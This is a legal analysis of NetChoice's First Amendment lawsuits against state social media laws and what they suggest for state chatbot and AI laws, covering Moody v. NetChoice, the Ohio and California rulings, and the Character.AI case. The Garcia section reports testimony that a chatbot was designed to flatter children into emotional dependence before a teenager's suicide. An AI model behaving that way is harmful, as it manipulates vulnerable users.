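# NetChoice's First Amendment Suits Against State Social Media Laws as a Forecast for State AI Laws

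## How a First Amendment suit against a state internet law works

NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies. Since 2021 it has sued more than a dozen US states over laws on social media and other online services, usually arguing that they violate the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. Many of these laws limit what minors may do online, and trial courts blocked most of the early ones. States have since turned to chatbots and generative AI, and opponents of the new bills cite NetChoice's victories to predict that courts will block the AI laws too. Whether that follows depends on exactly what courts decide in these suits, each of which involves several separate decisions.

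### NetChoice and its members

Courthouse News dates NetChoice's founding to 2001 and lists Amazon, Google, Lyft, Meta, PayPal, Snap, Waymo and X among its members. Several develop AI. Google makes the Gemini models, Meta and Amazon train their own language models, and Waymo runs driverless cars. But the *Cleland Declaration* (Cleland, 2026), a sworn statement by NetChoice's general counsel in a suit over a California law on social media feeds, names neither OpenAI nor Anthropic as a member. Cleland listed members as examples, and membership changes, so the omission is weak evidence about whether either company belongs today.

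US courts let an association sue on its members' behalf, so one case can protect dozens of companies without any of them having to appear as the plaintiff. Critics think companies sue this way to avoid being named. Accountable Tech, in its *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024), accused large technology companies of using NetChoice to attack popular laws while they "protect their brands from backlash". NetChoice's experience is probably another reason to sue through it. On its *About Us* page, NetChoice describes an early suit against Maine over a law on minors' use of online services, which ended with an injunction and, in 2010, the law's repeal. It has since set up a litigation center, and LexisNexis, in *NetChoice’s Leadership of Tech’s Legal Fights with States*, called it the industry's chief litigator.

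### The stages of a suit

NetChoice sued Minnesota on April 29, 2026, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is a useful example because it covers every stage of such a suit. The Minnesota law requires social media platforms to show a mental health warning each time a user opens the service. The user must leave or acknowledge the potential for harm, and no one can turn the warning off permanently. One of the approved texts reads "The app shows what gets clicks, not what is true." Because a complaint is an advocate's document, it also helps to look at the other side through Ohio's defense of a law requiring parental consent before children under 16 use social media.

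NetChoice sues the officials who enforce a law, typically the state attorney general, and usually files before the law takes effect. The court first considers whether NetChoice has standing, the right to bring the claim. An association has standing if some of its members could sue on their own, if the case fits the association's purpose, and if the members need not take part individually. NetChoice named ten members whose services the Minnesota law covers, including Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube. It argued that a purely legal dispute about compelled speech, meaning a legal duty to state something the speaker would not otherwise say, does not require evidence from each of them. That argument is weaker when the outcome depends on how a particular company's product works. After NetChoice's challenge to California's limits on social media feeds largely failed, several large companies sued the state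 in their own names, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

NetChoice also claims standing to assert the rights of its members' users. This matters a great deal in cases about minors, because an age limit shuts out the child, not the company. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether NetChoice has this standing. NetChoice relies on a 2025 decision of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Mississippi. In the Ohio case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a Sixth Circuit majority held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of minor users, according to MLex's *US appeals court vacates preliminary injunction against Ohio social media law* (2026). Ohio had argued in its Attorney General's *Appeal Brief* (2025) that NetChoice does not adequately represent children. The interests of platforms and children may differ, because platforms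 profit from children's attention.

The challenger must also choose how much of the law to attack. A facial challenge is a claim that the law is invalid in general, while an as-applied challenge is a claim that it is invalid as applied to a particular party or service. Courts require more for a facial challenge because a win can remove the law for everyone. Since the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024, a challenger bringing a facial claim has had to work through the law's full range of applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest.

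NetChoice usually replies that the range hardly matters, because the law burdens speech in the same way wherever it applies. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organization, supported that argument in the Ohio case in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Appellee* (2025), but the Sixth Circuit did not accept the argument. In Minnesota, NetChoice brought both a facial challenge and a narrower one covering only the services of its ten named members, so it could lose the broad claim and still win the narrower one.

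A First Amendment challenge can succeed only if the law regulates speech. In its social media suits, NetChoice argues that the speech includes both users' posts and the platforms' curation, meaning how they select, rank and remove those posts. States tend to respond that they are regulating conduct. Ohio, for example, argued that its consent rule regulated contracts, which states have long restricted for children. If a court agrees that a law regulates only conduct, the state needs only a rational basis for it and will nearly always win.

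If the law regulates speech, the court must decide how strictly to review it. A content-based law, one that applies because of the subject or message of speech, normally faces strict scrutiny, which it survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding and requires an important or substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law.

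NetChoice often points to a law's definitions to argue that the law is content-based. Minnesota's definition of a social media platform excludes single-purpose community groups for education or public safety, and NetChoice argues that nobody can apply that exemption without looking at what the groups discuss. It adds that compelled speech triggers strict scrutiny on its own. If a court treated the required warnings as commercial speech, they would face intermediate scrutiny, which NetChoice argues they would also fail. A more lenient rule covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about the terms of a commercial service, but NetChoice argues at length that it does not apply because researchers dispute how social media affects mental health.

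The state then has to show that the law meets the standard. Under strict scrutiny, Minnesota would have to identify an actual problem and prove that nothing less restrictive would solve it. NetChoice's complaint lists many alternatives, including public information campaigns, digital literacy lessons in schools, and the parental controls already in phones, browsers and routers. It also quotes the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on "known evidence gaps" about social media and young people's mental health.

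The test a court applies largely determines the result. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, but intermediate scrutiny leaves states meaningful room to regulate. In 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025) discusses that decision alongside NetChoice's own cases.

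The suits often add claims that a law is too vague to follow and that federal law preempts (overrides) it, as in the 2025 Arkansas suit described in *Internet group files another federal suit over Arkansas social media laws* (Grajeda, 2025).

A challenger who wins gets an injunction, but it may not protect companies outside the case. NetChoice asked the Minnesota court to stop enforcement against its covered members. The first injunction in Ohio protected only NetChoice "or its member organizations", according to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025). An order like that would not directly protect an AI developer outside the association, though the developer could cite the court's reasoning in its own suit. The same Ohio judge later enjoined the entire act, according to Internet Cases.

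### Why a preliminary injunction is a prediction

Much of the record behind the forecast consists of preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that block a law while the case continues. A trial judge grants one largely on a prediction that the challenger will win. The judge also weighs the harm to each side, and often rules before the parties have gathered their evidence. LexisNexis counted temporary injunctions in nine of NetChoice's first ten suits over state social media laws, up to the Utah order of September 2024.

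The Mississippi case shows that a justice can predict a NetChoice victory and still leave a law in force. The Fifth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction against the state's age-verification law, and a trial judge reinstated the injunction in June 2025, according to the case history in Law360's *Netchoice, LLC v. Fitch*. The Fifth Circuit then let the law take effect, and the Supreme Court declined to step in. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional" but agreed with that outcome because he thought NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it.

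A permanent injunction is stronger evidence, since it follows a ruling on the merits. NetChoice (2025) counted four in its review of the year. Those in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana concerned age verification or parental consent, while the one in Maryland struck down a ban on telling customers that a digital advertising tax had raised prices. But appeals courts can undo permanent injunctions too. NetChoice's Minnesota complaint cited ten trial court rulings against laws that burden access to social media, and seven weeks later the Sixth Circuit reversed the one from Ohio. That reversal has not yet taken effect because, according to NetChoice's *Litigation Center* page, the Sixth Circuit put its decision on hold pending Supreme Court review.

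### The forecast for AI laws

NetChoice made the forecast most bluntly in its March 4, 2026 testimony on Michigan's Senate Bill 760, which concerns companion chatbots (AI systems built or used for continuing personal conversation). NetChoice (2026) told legislators that federal courts had enjoined similar age-verification laws in California, Utah, Arkansas, Ohio, Louisiana and Texas, and that Michigan's version "would face the same fate". It also argued that chatbots, like books, films, newspapers and websites, are a way for ideas to reach people.

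From 2027, the Michigan bill could make an operator liable even if it didn't know that a user was a minor. NetChoice argued that age verification would be the only practical way to comply, not that the bill orders it. The testimony gives little attention to this difference, but a court would have to accept NetChoice's argument before the six precedents were close matches.

FIRE makes a more careful version of the argument than NetChoice does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, Coleman (2026) testified for FIRE before a Kentucky legislative committee that AI is a tool people use to communicate, so existing doctrine covers both those who build it and those who use it. The slides for the testimony, *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), pair each kind of AI rule with a social media precedent: *Moody* for AI outputs, the Ohio trial court's ruling for age checks, and a California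 case for disclosure duties. Coleman expected AI laws that use the same mechanisms to face "similar constitutional scrutiny", but did not promise that courts would reach the same results.

Michigan, Kentucky, Ohio and Tennessee are all in the Sixth Circuit. A federal judge in Michigan or Kentucky would now have to start from the appeals court's Ohio decision rather than the trial court ruling that NetChoice and FIRE had in mind, unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise.

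Leaving standing and the facial challenge aside, the forecast depends on three steps:

1. AI output must count as speech.
2. Courts must apply a demanding test to the law.
3. The state must fail that test.

The social media cases are least helpful on whether AI output is speech, because they involve people's posts, which are clearly speech, while a chatbot composes its replies itself. In *Same old playbook, new target*, FIRE argues that the First Amendment protects the developer who designed the chatbot and the user who prompts it, not the machine. In 2025 a federal judge hearing claims against the chatbot company Character.AI declined to rule on whether chatbot output is speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

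Opponents of the forecast also contest the level of scrutiny. Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that chatbots have far weaker First Amendment protection than social media because they respond to individual users and are not public squares, so states may require age verification and parental oversight.

As of late November 2026, NetChoice had apparently not sued over an AI-specific law. The case menu on its website, shown beside the press release *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), listed 27 cases on November 13, and none of the titles suggests such a suit. Two suits that followed later that month concern New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*) and Vermont's age-appropriate design code (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). The group has worked on AI mainly through testimony,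 letters urging vetoes, regulatory comments and friend-of-the-court briefs, including one supporting Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Other plaintiffs, including the AI developer xAI, brought the early court challenges to state AI laws.

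## Whether curated feeds and AI output count as protected speech

The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) is the leading authority on whether online curation is speech, and both NetChoice's supporters and its opponents rely on it. The Court ruled against NetChoice on how it had argued its case, but the Court's long discussion of curation mostly favored the platforms. It left open how far that reasoning extends to automated systems.

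### What the Supreme Court decided

The case concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas whose supporters accused large platforms of suppressing conservative views. Florida's law covers platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. It restricts them from removing political candidates, demoting posts by or about candidates, or disfavoring news organizations because of what they publish. A platform that removes or alters a post must also give the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days. Texas's law applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users and forbids them to remove, demote or otherwise disfavor posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Users can appeal a removal, and the platform has 14 days to resolve the appeal.

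NetChoice and another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, brought facial challenges to both laws, and trial judges blocked both. The appeals courts split in 2022. The Eleventh Circuit upheld most of the Florida injunction, reasoning that a platform exercises editorial judgment when it removes a post. The Fifth Circuit reversed the Texas injunction, holding that content moderation is "not speech" and that, even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

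All nine justices agreed to vacate both appeals court judgments because nobody had compared each law's unconstitutional applications with the rest, as a facial challenge requires. That reason did not depend on whether curation is speech. The parties had argued almost entirely about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and had not worked out whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filtering, customer reviews on Etsy or payments on Venmo. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, sent both cases back for the lower courts to do that analysis. A facial challenge to a broadly worded AI law would probably run into the same difficulty, since "artificial intelligence" can cover a chatbot, a spam filter and a fraud detector.

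Kagan then addressed curation because she expected the Fifth Circuit to repeat its mistake otherwise. She relied on older cases in which the Court had barred Florida from forcing a newspaper to print candidates' replies and Massachusetts from forcing parade organizers to include a group whose message they rejected. She concluded that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive, even if the compiler includes nearly everything. Facebook and YouTube select and arrange speech in this way when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds.

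She contrasted those cases with two in which the host lost. A shopping mall had to admit people handing out leaflets, and law schools had to admit military recruiters, because neither host was expressing anything by admitting them. An AI company that relies on *Moody* therefore has to show that it is more like the newspaper than the mall.

The Court did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. Kagan wrote that Texas's aim of changing the balance of views on the platforms would fail under either test. She added that states could still regulate NetChoice's members on many other subjects. *Moody* would be a strong precedent against a law ordering chatbots to give politically balanced answers, but it offers much less guidance on a law meant to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm.

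The weight of the majority's discussion of curation is also debatable. ABA Journal reported that Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called everything beyond the ruling on facial challenges "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that the decision did not need. Only five justices joined the passages that apply the older cases to Facebook and YouTube, and one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote separately to raise doubts about some algorithms. Commentary in Reason (2025) suggests her concurrence may signal future departures from the majority's approach.

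### Feeds that respond to the user

The main question *Moody* left open is whether a feed counts as protected speech when its algorithm "respond[s] solely to how users act online", giving people what they appear to want without regard to independent content standards. Kagan wrote in footnote 5 that the Court was not dealing with such feeds. Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds were different because their standards include many "user-agnostic judgments" about what deserves promotion.

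Barrett wrote in her concurrence that if people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked, without answering, whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to determine what is hateful. She wrote that technology "may attenuate the connection" between moderation and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression, and that the answer would vary from platform to platform.

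The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, thinks the First Amendment does not protect engagement-driven feeds. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reads *Moody* as protecting curation under a platform's guidelines, such as a ban on pro-Nazi posts, because it reflects a value judgment. EPIC's *Amicus Brief NetChoice v Bonta SB 976* (2025) argued that using surveillance data to generate addictive feeds is not expressive. Real feeds usually combine guideline-based curation with data-driven targeting, which complicates this argument. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* asked whether a little moderation would protect everything else an algorithm does, and found the answer unclear.

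EPIC filed its brief in NetChoice's challenge to SB 976, California's law on "addictive feeds". Unless a parent consents, the law restricts platforms from using information about a minor to choose which other users' posts to show that minor. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block that part of the law. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and that one that responds only to users' behavior "probably is not expressive".

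Nelson did not decide where any particular feed falls on this spectrum. He upheld the trial judge's conclusion that NetChoice lacked standing to bring an as-applied challenge to the feed rules, because a court would have to examine how each member's algorithm works. NetChoice had named six platforms it said the law covered, but described the operations of only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in any detail. The facial challenge also failed for lack of evidence. In *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, EPIC welcomed the result, but the ruling is narrower than the position EPIC had argued for. The panel was also reviewing the trial judge's decision under a deferential standard. In its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025), NetChoice asked a larger panel of judges to reconsider the case, arguing that the first panel had wrongly limited *Moody*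 and offered no workable test in its place.

NetChoice did win on a smaller provision, which barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. Nelson treated the provision as a content-based restriction on speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found that it would probably fail. He treated like counts as speech even though software produces them automatically, which slightly helps the case for protecting AI output. However, a platform that displays a like count has at least decided what kind of fact to tell its users.

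Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida gave platforms a firmer answer when the *Moody* case returned to his court. His *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the First Amendment applies to "mixed curation", in which human editorial discretion drives some choices and algorithms or AI drive others. The state had argued that algorithms pick whatever will keep users on a platform longer, and that they do so without human involvement. Hinkle replied "Perhaps so" to the first claim and "Not so" to the second, reasoning that people adopt the content standards and build algorithms that incorporate them.

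NetChoice presented the June 18 order as leaving no doubt that the First Amendment protects curation, but Hinkle's view was more qualified. He wrote that a platform mainly devoted to keeping users engaged "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would be unconstitutional elsewhere. Nelson considers an algorithm's design when deciding whether it is expressive at all, while Hinkle would consider the design later, when asking whether the state has justified its law. Under Nelson's approach, a chatbot that adapts to its user might get no First Amendment protection, and the state would then need only a rational basis for its law, whereas under Hinkle's the state would still have to satisfy some form of heightened scrutiny.

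The Eleventh Circuit's latest decision fits Hinkle's approach. In October 2026 it allowed Florida to enforce a separate law restricting minors' social media accounts. *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* (White, 2026) reports that the judges thought the law implicates the First Amendment but is probably content-neutral and would probably survive. A company can therefore establish that its service involves speech and still lose the case.

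Five years after NetChoice sued, Judge Hinkle agreed that several provisions of Florida's 2021 law are unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications, but he refused to rule for NetChoice without a trial because the evidence did not settle how those applications compared with the rest. NetChoice had added what it called an as-applied claim, but the claim covered a whole class of its members' websites, so Hinkle held it to much the same standard as a facial challenge. He also denied Florida's motion, because the state's defense rested entirely on the theory that the First Amendment did not apply. Atkins (2026), in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*, reported that the judge had set a trial without a jury for September.

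### From curation to generation

Unlike the feeds in *Moody*, which arrange other people's posts, a chatbot composes its own replies. An author normally has at least as strong a claim to First Amendment protection as an editor, so this difference would help a company that could call the replies its own speech. But no one at the company wrote them, and usually no one there has seen them.

Supporters of protection answer that human choices shape AI output. Developers decide what to train a model on, which answers to reward, and what standing instructions to give it about tone and forbidden subjects. Those instructions can function much like Facebook's community standards, because they express a view about what is acceptable and apply to every user. Detailed rules would also put a developer closer to Barrett's example of an algorithm that implements a human decision than to her example of owners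 who ask an AI to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what qualifies.

This argument seems stronger for some outputs than for others. If a developer instructs a model never to praise terrorism, the model's refusal carries out a human choice fairly directly. Such a choice is harder to find behind a companion chatbot's affectionate reply to one lonely user, especially if the developer has mainly trained it to keep people talking. Such a reply begins to resemble the feeds in footnote 5. But most commercial chatbots combine general rules with adaptation to the user, so Hinkle's reasoning about mixed curation would help their developers if courts extended it to generated text.

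Another argument rests on users' rights. The First Amendment protects a right to receive information as well as a right to speak, and users may have that right even if it is unclear who the speaker is. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in the Character.AI litigation, stressed that people use AI to find information as well as to communicate. On this view, a state that restricts what a chatbot may tell an adult restricts what the adult may learn. The argument doesn't require identifying a speaker, but it doesn't fully avoid the question of whether AI output is speech, because the right is usually described as a right to receive speech.

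Opponents of protecting AI output as speech argue that speech requires someone who means something by it, and that nobody intends the particular message a language model calculates. They also describe chatbots as products, which the law has long held to safety standards. Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI's designers had given its chatbots humanlike mannerisms, a detailed memory and a habit of flattering users in order to make children emotionally dependent (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). A court could treat complaints about some of those features as complaints about design rather than speech. That distinction is less helpful when the alleged harm comes from what the chatbot said, as much of it did in Garcia's own case.

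Winning First Amendment protection for AI output could also leave developers more exposed to liability. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. After *Moody*, the Third Circuit reasoned in a case against TikTok that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech, Section 230 may not protect the platform from suits over them. Huddleston (2026), in *New Moderator's Dilemma*, expects such issues to become more complicated as AI companies face suits over content that their programs produce. A developer that claims a chatbot's replies as its own speech will have a harder time arguing that the replies are someone else's content.

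### What the judge decided in Garcia

Garcia's lawsuit gave a federal court an early chance to rule on these arguments. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued its developer, Character Technologies, the company's founders, and Google. Unlike xAI's challenges to new state AI laws, her suit claimed harm under existing law, and the First Amendment was raised as a defense.

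Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the company argued that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. It also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate users' right to receive the chatbots' speech. Garcia's lawyers cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, which midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk* calls one of free speech law's odder precedents. The *Miles* court rejected the free speech claim of a "talking" cat because a cat is not a person. The comparison does not settle much because the company was relying on the rights of human beings, not the chatbot's.

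On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the lawsuit against Character AI to proceed. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared chatbots to protected media, but she wanted them to show that the two were alike in ways that mattered. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* highlights the heading of this part of her order, which says that the court is not prepared to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

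Conway decided only that the company had not yet shown enough to end the case on free speech grounds. Some reports overstated this. TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* said that free speech protections cannot apply to a chatbot, and Courthouse News reported that Conway had said the models "are not speech". According to the Free Speech Center, she also let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights, including a right to receive the chatbots' "speech". That conclusion is in some tension with her refusal to say whether there was any speech to receive.

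The order drew criticism from people who thought the answer was obvious. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said the ruling was wrong, and FIRE argued that it broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. FIRE supported an immediate appeal, as did the digital rights groups CDT and EFF in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). However, a defendant has no automatic right to appeal at that point, and the case was still pending when Garcia testified in September 2025. The parties later settled before an appeals court ruled on whether chatbot output is speech, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

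## Limits on minors' access, from social media to chatbots

Most of NetChoice's wins have come against laws that restrict what minors can do online, and those laws are the closest models for the new chatbot bills. Arkansas, Utah and Ohio passed broadly similar laws, and the judges who reviewed them disagreed mainly about who may assert a child's rights and how narrowly a state must tailor its law.

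### Arkansas and Utah

Arkansas has lost to NetChoice over three laws, all before Judge Timothy Brooks. Act 689 of 2023 required large social media companies to verify new users' ages and get a parent's consent for anyone under 18. Brooks blocked the law temporarily in August 2023 and permanently in March 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge*, he applied strict scrutiny because which companies the law covered depended on content and speaker. He also found the law's definitions of those companies too vague. He wrote that Arkansas "takes a hatchet to adults’ and minors’ protected speech alike" when the Constitution called for a scalpel. The law affected adults because they too would have had to prove their age.

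Brooks wrote that "unfettered social media access can and does harm minors", a line that a Sixth Circuit judge later quoted. Better evidence of harm would therefore probably not have saved Act 689, because its main defect was that it burdened too much speech.

Arkansas passed two more laws in 2025. Act 901 concerned harmful design features, and Brooks blocked it that December. Act 900 would have stopped platforms from sending minors notifications between 10pm and 6am unless their parents chose otherwise, but he blocked it on April 20, 2026, according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026). Both orders are preliminary injunctions.

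Act 900 also came close to regulating chatbots. *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a provision that barred platforms from practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in a minor, including "engagement with online bots that appear human". Brooks held the provision void for vagueness, which is a limited defeat for the state because a legislature can fix vagueness by saying more exactly what it forbids. A ban on a chatbot telling a child that it is human, for example, would be much clearer, although it would raise its own free speech questions.

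Utah's 2024 law required social media companies to estimate users' ages and to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for minors. In *NetChoice v. Reyes*, a federal judge preliminarily blocked the law in September 2024. He applied strict scrutiny because the law treated social interaction differently from other kinds of speech. He also thought the law was too narrow to serve its purpose, since minors could still find the same features on other kinds of sites. Utah appealed to the Tenth Circuit. Two of the Sixth Circuit judges cited the ruling in June 2026, and neither noted any reversal.

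### How Ohio won

Ohio passed its parental consent law in 2023. A covered site must deny access to a child under 16 whose parent has not consented, and must give parents a list of its content moderation features. Fines are up to $1,000 a day at first and up to $10,000 a day after 90 days. The law contains no age-verification provision, and Ohio's lawyer told the trial judge that a site would not have to catch a child who "fibs". This makes Ohio's law less burdensome than Arkansas's Act 689, at least for adults.

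The trial judge permanently enjoined the law in April 2025, and a divided Sixth Circuit panel reversed on June 18, 2026. Each of the three judges wrote separately, and the panel decided less than the result suggests.

| Question | Judge Clay | Judge Batchelder | Judge Ritz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can NetChoice assert minors' rights? | No | No | Yes |
| Does strict scrutiny apply? | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
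| Does the law survive it? | Yes | Did not decide | No |
| Who should win? | Ohio | Ohio | NetChoice |

Only Judge Eric Clay concluded that the law survives strict scrutiny, so that conclusion does not bind trial judges in Michigan, Kentucky or Tennessee. The ruling on standing had two votes and could harm AI companies more.

Clay accepted Ohio's argument that the platforms' profit motive conflicts with children's interests. He was not sure that a well-informed child would object to the law. He called the conflict unusual and did not expect the same outcome where the interests of a platform and its users were better aligned. Judge Alice Batchelder compared the dispute to one between a seller and its customers over a consumer protection law. She added that minors can sue for themselves, as a group of them did in Texas.

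Judge Kevin Ritz, in dissent, answered that the two sides' interests have to match only on the right at stake. He cited a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer, although the seller had an obvious profit motive. In his view, a platform's desire to keep its young users makes it a good advocate for their right to be there. Ritz's reading of the precedents seems stronger, but two judges disagreed with him.

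Batchelder then decided the case on the facial challenge. After *Moody*, the trial judge had asked whether the parties wanted to add evidence, and NetChoice said the record was sufficient. But NetChoice had not shown what all the covered services do, so Batchelder could not weigh the law's unconstitutional applications against the rest. A challenger with a fuller record could avoid this part of her reasoning.

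Clay did reach the merits, and he distinguished Ohio's law from the one in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. He gave two main reasons. First, California had restricted a particular kind of content, while Ohio's law "says nothing about what subject matter" children may see once they have consent. Second, Ohio had stronger evidence. California had admitted it could not show a direct causal link, and its studies found only tiny effects, no different from those of other violent media. Ohio had the Surgeon General's advisory and research connecting social media with depression and other serious harms.

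In *Brown*, the Supreme Court had also doubted that a state helps parents by punishing companies that speak to children without parental approval. Clay replied that Ohio wanted parents involved because their involvement would itself reduce the harm, not because the state was guessing at what they would want to forbid.

Ritz found none of this convincing. The Court in *Brown* had assumed that violent games were a serious social problem and struck the law down anyway. He argued that if social media is as dangerous as Ohio believes, a single act of consent does little about it, because the child can then use the site unsupervised for years. He also noted that Ohio exempts some sites where users only comment on established news outlets' content, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law ignores subject matter. Clay himself had relied on that exemption to find the law content-based.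 This is the weakest point in his opinion, and it gives NetChoice a good argument for further review.

Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the ruling an "unusual setback" for NetChoice. NetChoice said the ruling "broke with a clear national consensus", but this overstates the consensus, since the Eleventh Circuit has let Florida enforce its own restrictions.

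On August 5, the Sixth Circuit refused to reconsider its decision on Ohio's parental consent law, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). On August 17, it put the decision on hold in an order in *NetChoice, LLC v. David Yost* (2026) that gives NetChoice 90 days from the final judgment to petition the Supreme Court. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) still described the petition as "upcoming" on October 23 and reported that another filing had previewed its arguments.

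### What the Supreme Court has changed

The Supreme Court has not ruled on the merits of a parental consent law for social media. Its most relevant decision is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 ruling on age checks for pornography sites. States may keep children from seeing sexual material that is harmful to minors, though adults have a right to see it. The Court reasoned that an age check burdens adults only incidentally, so it applied intermediate scrutiny.

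States now cite *Paxton* to defend much broader age limits. But minors have a right to see most of what is on social media, and they probably have a right to most of their conversations with chatbots too, if chatbot output is speech. *Paxton* would be most useful to a state that required age checks only for chatbots that produce sexual material. A law covering every general-purpose chatbot would look more like Arkansas's. Clay even cited *Paxton* against Ohio, for the point that a law burdening protected speech needs more than a rational basis.

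The Supreme Court has also let two broader laws operate during appeals. The first is Mississippi's law requiring age verification and parental consent on social media, which the Court refused to block in August 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Lynn Fitch, Attorney General of Mississippi*, Kavanaugh (2025) predicted that NetChoice would eventually win, basing this on the Court's case law "as it currently stands", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to block Mississippi social media age-verification law*. That wording leaves the Court room to change the case law.

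The second law, Texas's App Store Accountability Act, makes app stores responsible for children's access. It restricts minors' access "on an app-by-app and download-by-download basis", as its challengers put it in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court urged to block Texas app store age verification law*, and does not let parents consent to everything at once. A trial judge blocked the law in December 2025, but a Fifth Circuit panel let Texas enforce it. In its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), ITIF, a technology think tank that opposes the law, complained that the panel had treated much of the internet as commercial speech and applied a lax form of intermediate scrutiny. On July 6, 2026, the justices left the panel's order in place, and the docket in the Supreme Court's *Computer & Communications Industry Association, Applicant v. Ken Paxton* (2026) lists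 no opinion.

This law already affects AI companies, because chatbots are apps too. A state that regulates app downloads can require a parent's approval before a child downloads a chatbot, without passing a chatbot law or defining "chatbot". But a child could still open many chatbots in a browser.

An emergency order of this kind decides only whether a state can enforce a law during the appeal. The justices usually act within weeks, without hearing argument, and consider who would be harmed by waiting as well as who is likely to win. When they give no reasons, outsiders cannot tell which consideration was decisive. In the Mississippi case, Kavanaugh relied on the balance of harms, but the other justices did not explain their votes. Whatever the justices' reasons, companies have to comply during the appeal, which can take years.

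### A parental consent rule for chatbots

Ohio's law would not cover an ordinary chatbot because it applies only to services where users can interact with each other, build profiles, list their connections and post content that others can see. A state would need a new law to cover chatbots. Suppose that law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account with a companion chatbot, but exempts customer service bots and homework helpers.

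A court following the Arkansas reasoning would probably strike down the law. Brooks let NetChoice assert users' rights in 2023, so the court would consider the child's right to receive information and to express thoughts to the chatbot. The company would not have to prove that the chatbot's replies are the company's own speech. The exemptions would look content-based because an official would have to determine what a conversation is about to apply them. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why it barred minors from every companion chatbot, including carefully designed ones, when it could have required safer settings or better parental controls.

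A court in the Sixth Circuit would first ask whose rights are at stake. Like a social media platform, a companion chatbot company profits from children's attention, and its hold on them may be even closer because the child's relationship is with the product itself. The company would therefore probably have to rely on its own rights rather than the children's. That limit hurt NetChoice relatively little in the social media cases, since Clay and Ritz both accepted that platforms speak when they curate. But courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is the company's own speech, so the standing ruling takes away the argument AI companies most need, that a law violates their users' rights.

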